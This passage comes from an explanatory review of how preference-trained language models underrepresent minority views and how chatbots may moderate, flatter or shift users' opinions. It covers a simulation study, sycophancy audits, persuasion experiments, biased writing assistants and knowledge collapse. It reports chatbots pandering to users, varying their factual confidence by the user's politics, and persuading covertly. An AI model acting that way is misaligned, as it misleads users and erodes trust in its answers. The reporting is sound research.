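Xiao and colleagues designed a penalty that makes the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences exactly, regardless of the original model's probabilities. In the running example, the new probabilities would be 70, 25 and 5 percent. But this version didn't use the original model to keep the text normal, and one small model's output became close to gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure that is usually low for fluent text, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training.

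They then applied the new penalty only to text to which the original model assigned a high enough probability. Compared with standard training, the restricted penalty brought two models' preferences 29 and 41 percent closer to the reward model's, by the researchers' own measure. The restriction may be a problem for rare views, though, because an unusual opinion in unusual language could fall below the threshold and get the ordinary penalty.

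In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues find that current post-training can make models worse at adapting to examples in the prompt, covering the possible answers and matching a target distribution. They train models further on a collection of tasks that exercise these abilities, and report improvements in all three. To their knowledge, theirs is the first method to match target distributions better than pretrained models do. This matters for minority views because a pretrained model's mix of views depends on who wrote its training text, and undoing the effects of preference training would only restore that mix.

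### Whether the recovered views are stereotypes

A model that adds a missing group's perspective can get it wrong. Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt moved a model's answers closer to that country's opinions, but Kazemi and colleagues note that the answers could also reflect harmful stereotypes. The coverage figures for book reviews can't rule this out. They show that a persona's review contains points that some readers made, but those readers may not be like the persona.

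Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring whether a prompt moves the model towards the group or merely away from its default. If *D* is a distance between two sets of answers, such as total variation, the improvement is

*D*(default, group) − *D*(prompted, group).

For the shopkeepers in the earlier example, whose views a model exaggerated, this is 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25, so the default answer represented their views better.

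The objection is weaker for positions that people have defended in print. Anyone can compare a model's case for a land tax with Henry George's. No text has the same authority about what Hausa speakers think of migration, so an answer that sounds authentic may only match what outsiders expect. For groups like this, Wu and Bodhwani consider people's choices and ratings better evidence than a demographic label. A developer could give the model a sample of real survey answers, including ones that contradict each other, instead of telling it to speak as a typical member of the group.

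## What mainstream-leaning models do to their users and to public debate

If a chatbot leaves out a view, its users can still read about it elsewhere. The omission matters more if their views gradually move closer to the chatbot's answers. Matthews and Williams, who expect language models to spread shared facts and expert opinion, hope for something like this. Other writers fear it, because people who all consult similar models may end up with fewer ideas between them. Both camps assume that chatbots change people's opinions and bring them closer together, but a chatbot could also have little influence or agree with each user.

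### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

The most widely discussed evidence that chatbots moderate opinion is an analysis by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch. The *Financial Times* published it on March 28, 2026, under a headline suggesting that AI may be the opposite of social media, according to Language Log. According to Hvylya's account of the method, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had chatbots discuss each one several times with simulated users. Half of these users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas that reflected real Americans' beliefs. He matched simulated users to chatbots using polling data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

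Grok moved the simulated users towards the centre-right on average, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. Users who started at either extreme moved towards the middle, even when the chatbot knew their politics. Chatbots also almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, although these beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than among the public (quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?*, a 2026 blog post that criticises the analysis).

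The simulated users were language models, so the analysis didn't observe anyone changing their mind. In UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80 percent of the weight on the user's initial opinion and 20 percent on the chatbot's answer. If *u* is the initial opinion and *m* is the chatbot's answer, the final opinion is

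0.8*u* + 0.2*m*.

If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, this formula guarantees that opinions converge. The standard deviation of opinions falls by 20 percent, so the variance, which is its square, falls by 36 percent (1 − 0.8²). These reductions come from the chosen weights, and the formula would give the same result even if real people ignored chatbots completely.

A chatbot that adapts to its users has less effect. Suppose its answer rises by *b* points for each point by which the user's opinion rises, so that *m* = *a* + *bu*. The final opinion is then

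0.2*a* + (0.8 + 0.2*b*)*u*,

and the spread is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2*b*. The table applies this to users on a scale from 0 to 10, with a chatbot that answers 5 to a user at 5.

| Slope *b* | Chatbot's answers to users at 0 and 10 | Their final opinions | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 5 | 1 and 9 | −36% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 0.5 and 9.5 | −19% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 and 9.5 | 0.1 and 9.9 | −4% |
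| 1 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | none |

Burn-Murdoch's conversations could measure the slope, but not how much weight people give to what chatbots say. If chatbots still pulled hardliners on both sides towards the middle after learning their politics, the slope must have been below 1 on average. This is useful evidence about what chatbots say, at least to other language models.

Users can also converge without becoming more moderate. A chatbot that answered 10 to everybody would reduce the spread by the same 20 percent, but it would do so by moving the user at 0 to 2 and leaving the user at 10 in place. People who choose chatbots that suit their politics converge less. If users at 0 talk to a chatbot that answers 4, and users at 10 talk to one that answers 6, they end up at 0.8 and 9.2, which is 8.4 points apart instead of 8.

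Rosen-Birch mainly objects to the 20 percent figure. He says Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science*, but that study tested models instructed to persuade people and doesn't support a universal 20 percent shift towards whatever a model says by default. He also doubts that one language model's response to another can stand in for a person's, particularly since models tend to be agreeable.

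Burn-Murdoch doesn't appear to have answered this criticism in public, but he discussed his data on Bluesky with the blogger behind From Arse to Elbow, who came away thinking that the data exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans. On this reading, the scale's "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's, and moving away from that extreme could mean becoming more conservative than Obama. The blogger also asks why the simulated opinions still form two camps instead of one large group in the middle. A simple explanation is that, if the slope in the formula is the same for everyone, averaging brings the camps closer together without changing the shape of the distribution.

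### Chatbots that agree with the user

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested how far ChatGPT and Grok adapt to their users. Simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in character, without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. They adapted most to users with extreme views.

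This finding and Burn-Murdoch's result can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Suppose that, on a scale where 5 is neutral, a chatbot answers 3 to a user at 0 and 7 to a user at 10. Each answer leans towards the user but is more moderate than the user's own position. The slope, or the change in the chatbot's answer for each point of change in the user's position, is 0.4, so under Burn-Murdoch's weights the spread would fall by 12 percent. If the slope is steeper for users near the ends of the scale, as the audit suggests, the moderating effect is weakest for the people Burn-Murdoch hoped it would help.

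The audit also found that the chatbots expressed more or less confidence in the same factual claims depending on what they inferred about the user's politics. This is more troubling for Matthews's argument, because people who disagree about immigration can't start from the same crime figures if one hears that the figures are solid and the other hears that they are doubtful.

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave opinionated statements to five chatbots of the time, and all five tended to agree, though to different degrees. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, expect the problem to grow as AI companies sell advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks ad revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $100 million. OpenAI says the ads don't influence the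 answers. Brady and Finkel reply that a company that depends on ads will want people to spend more time with its chatbot, and that flattery keeps people using it.

Brady and Finkel's argument challenges Williams's economic argument that companies make models accurate because they are selling expertise. Both incentives exist, and which is stronger may depend on who is paying. A law firm that buys a subscription loses money if the model flatters its lawyers, while someone chatting for free about politics may never notice the flattery. But Brady and Finkel are predicting from the history of social media, and they have no measurements of chatbots before and after the ads arrived.

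The weighted average also can't represent their worst case, in which a person who hears agreement every day might become more certain or more extreme. With a slope of 1, the formula leaves everyone's opinion unchanged. One experiment with real people gives some reason to doubt that agreement has this effect. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that they strengthened anyone's attitudes. Months of casual flattery could still have a different effect from a planned conversation.

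### Experiments with real people

Aldahoul and colleagues, who found that models often take strong positions on single issues, also tested whether those positions influence users' views. In early 2025 they asked 1,500 people about four policy proposals each. For each proposal, they randomly chose whether the person also had to talk to a chatbot for at least three minutes. They picked chatbots that expressed extreme views on the topic but didn't instruct them to persuade anyone.

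People who talked to a chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer it favoured. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing. Users requested information in two thirds of their messages and asked for the chatbot's own position in only 3.5 percent, which suggests that a model can influence people through the facts and arguments it selects. People who followed the news closely or knew a lot about language models were no less susceptible.

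These chatbots were moving people towards extreme positions, so the experiment supports the idea that chatbots influence their users' views, but not that they make those views more moderate. It also doesn't establish that a chatbot is more persuasive than other sources, because the comparison group typically spent 16 seconds on a question and received no information. Reading an encyclopedia article for three minutes might have had a similar effect to using the chatbot.

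Chatbots instructed to persuade can have a much larger effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared them with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they could supply more information more quickly. People may also resist them less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought its position was fixed, and were persuaded more.

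Every political campaign has access to this powerful tool, but *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of its effects in ordinary politics. The most likely explanation is that it does little to change people's political views, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

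The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing opinion on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

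| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a five-point scale | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

The covert argument had so little effect partly because people seldom raised topics that let the chatbot bring up basic income. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers chose a subject related to everyday worries about money and added features that steered people towards economics. Even among people who did encounter the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when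 the chatbot argued openly.

This experiment tests moderation well because the chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. If opinions follow a bell curve around the middle of the scale and everyone moves by the average amount towards the other side, the covert treatment would reduce the spread of opinion by about 3 percent and the open conversation by about 25 percent. Burn-Murdoch's formula gives a 20 percent reduction for a chatbot with a fixed answer. His weights therefore look plausible for people exposed to a deliberate attempt to persuade them, but much too high for ordinary use.

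A mainstream-leaning model's lean, unlike the covert chatbot's, can affect any political subject, including those users raise themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. A general lean could therefore affect more conversations than a campaign about basic income, although most would still be unaffected.

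Participants also noticed the covert argument to some extent. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the comparison group did and were less willing to keep using it. That reaction should discourage a company from pushing harder, but it offers less protection against an unintended lean that users share or have come to expect. The experiment may overstate a chatbot's influence, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably increased exposure. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could have more influence by also training the model to be more persuasive.

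Even if chatbots moderate people's opinions, politics may not become calmer. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on their willingness to respect their opponents' democratic rights.

### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can suggest the next phrase of an essay or email on any subject, even if the user never asks it about politics. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied how such suggestions influence users in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants.

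*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and others read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Afterwards, those who had received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's side on a five-point scale than those who had written alone. Even the roughly 30 percent who never accepted a suggestion had shifted. Reading the list had a weaker effect than receiving suggestions.

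The other experiment used GPT-4 and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, so the researchers could measure each person's change directly. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who received suggestions found them reasonable and balanced.

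Half a point is about the size of the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and roughly ten times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument. The scales and topics differ, so the comparison is loose. The effect was probably larger than that of the covert argument because everyone in the writing experiments was working on the relevant question and kept receiving suggestions. The researchers measured opinions soon afterwards and don't know whether the shift lasted. Some participants may have adjusted their survey answers to match what they had just written, though this can't easily explain the shift among those who accepted none of the suggestions.

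An average shift of half a point can leave people disagreeing exactly as much as before, if everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction. Opinions converge only if people who start further from the assistant's position move further towards it. The published averages are therefore better evidence that one company could shift public opinion than that everybody will think alike.

Writers could also come to discuss the same topics while keeping their own opinions. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. For example, a supporter and an opponent of rent control might both get suggestions about the supply of new housing. They may accept opposite claims about supply, and both may leave out tenants who are afraid to complain about repairs. A survey that measured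 only whether they support rent control would show no change in their disagreement.

### Knowledge collapse

Some researchers worry more about the effect of years of chatbot conversations than about any single one. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's 2025 definition of *knowledge collapse* as a "progressive narrowing over time" of "the set of information available to humans". The argument is that asking a chatbot is easier than going to a library, so fewer people will come across anything that chatbots leave out, even though it is still available in books. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) lists related worries about Wikipedia, scientific research and the knowledge of minority groups.

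The narrowing would speed up if model-written text also became training data. In the running example, suppose an assistant writes 20 percent of each new corpus and people write the rest. The assistant has had preference training at *β* = 1, which squares the shares before rescaling them. The table gives the shares of A, B and C under two assumptions about the people.

| Round of training | People repeat the mix of the previous corpus | People keep writing 70, 25 and 5 percent |
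|---|---|---|
| Start | 70%, 25%, 5% | 70%, 25%, 5% |
| 1 | 74%, 22%, 4% | 74%, 22%, 4% |
| 5 | 86%, 12%, 2% | 74%, 22%, 4% |
| 10 | 95%, 4%, 0.6% | 74%, 22%, 4% |

With the same assistant, view C nearly disappears in one case and loses about a fifth of its share in the other. The difference is whether people's own writing follows the models. If C's supporters keep writing as much as before, each new corpus largely restores what the assistant left out, but if they give up, or if nobody new learns about C, the losses accumulate. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a forecast of knowledge collapse needs to establish which case applies.

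The evidence on whether users adopt a model's views is mixed. The covert chatbot barely moved its users, which favours the right-hand column. The writing experiments are more worrying, because a writing assistant affects what people publish as well as their opinions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment on a simpler task, in which people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. When a biased AI system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33 percent of the time. This rate is a poor guide to political views, because people probably defend their opinions on abortion more firmly than their impressions of faces. It may be closer to how often they would accept a chatbot's answer on a subject they have never thought about.

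*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) simulates ten rounds in which models train on the output they collectively produce, with no human contribution. It finds that diversity among the models reduces the resulting decline in performance, though a group of models can still degenerate together. The test measured performance on a fixed set of correct text, so it doesn't show which opinions would disappear. Diversity may be hard to apply as a remedy to today's models, since the open pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared have very similar political leanings.

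*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that users are part of a feedback loop in which models favour common ways of writing and reasoning, users absorb these, and the users' text then trains later models. The review's strongest evidence for any part of this loop is about style. When language models polish Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and an author's politics, age, gender or personality becomes harder to predict from them.

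Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that uniformity has benefits. A shared style can make communication easier, protect writers from prejudice against their dialect, and protect their privacy by revealing less about them. A Nigerian applicant who polishes a cover letter with a language model may be judged more fairly without changing any opinions. A more uniform writing style is therefore only weak evidence that people think more alike.

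Polishing could still make minority views harder for later models to produce, even if the number of documents supporting those views stays the same. In the running example, a phrase that appeared in 60 percent of the C documents and 2 percent of the others raised the probability of C from 5 percent to about 61 percent. Suppose C's supporters start using a writing assistant that replaces the phrase with something more common, leaving it in only 10 percent of their documents. The phrase would then raise the probability of C to only about 21 percent, so the model would be much less likely to express C to a user who wrote like its older supporters.
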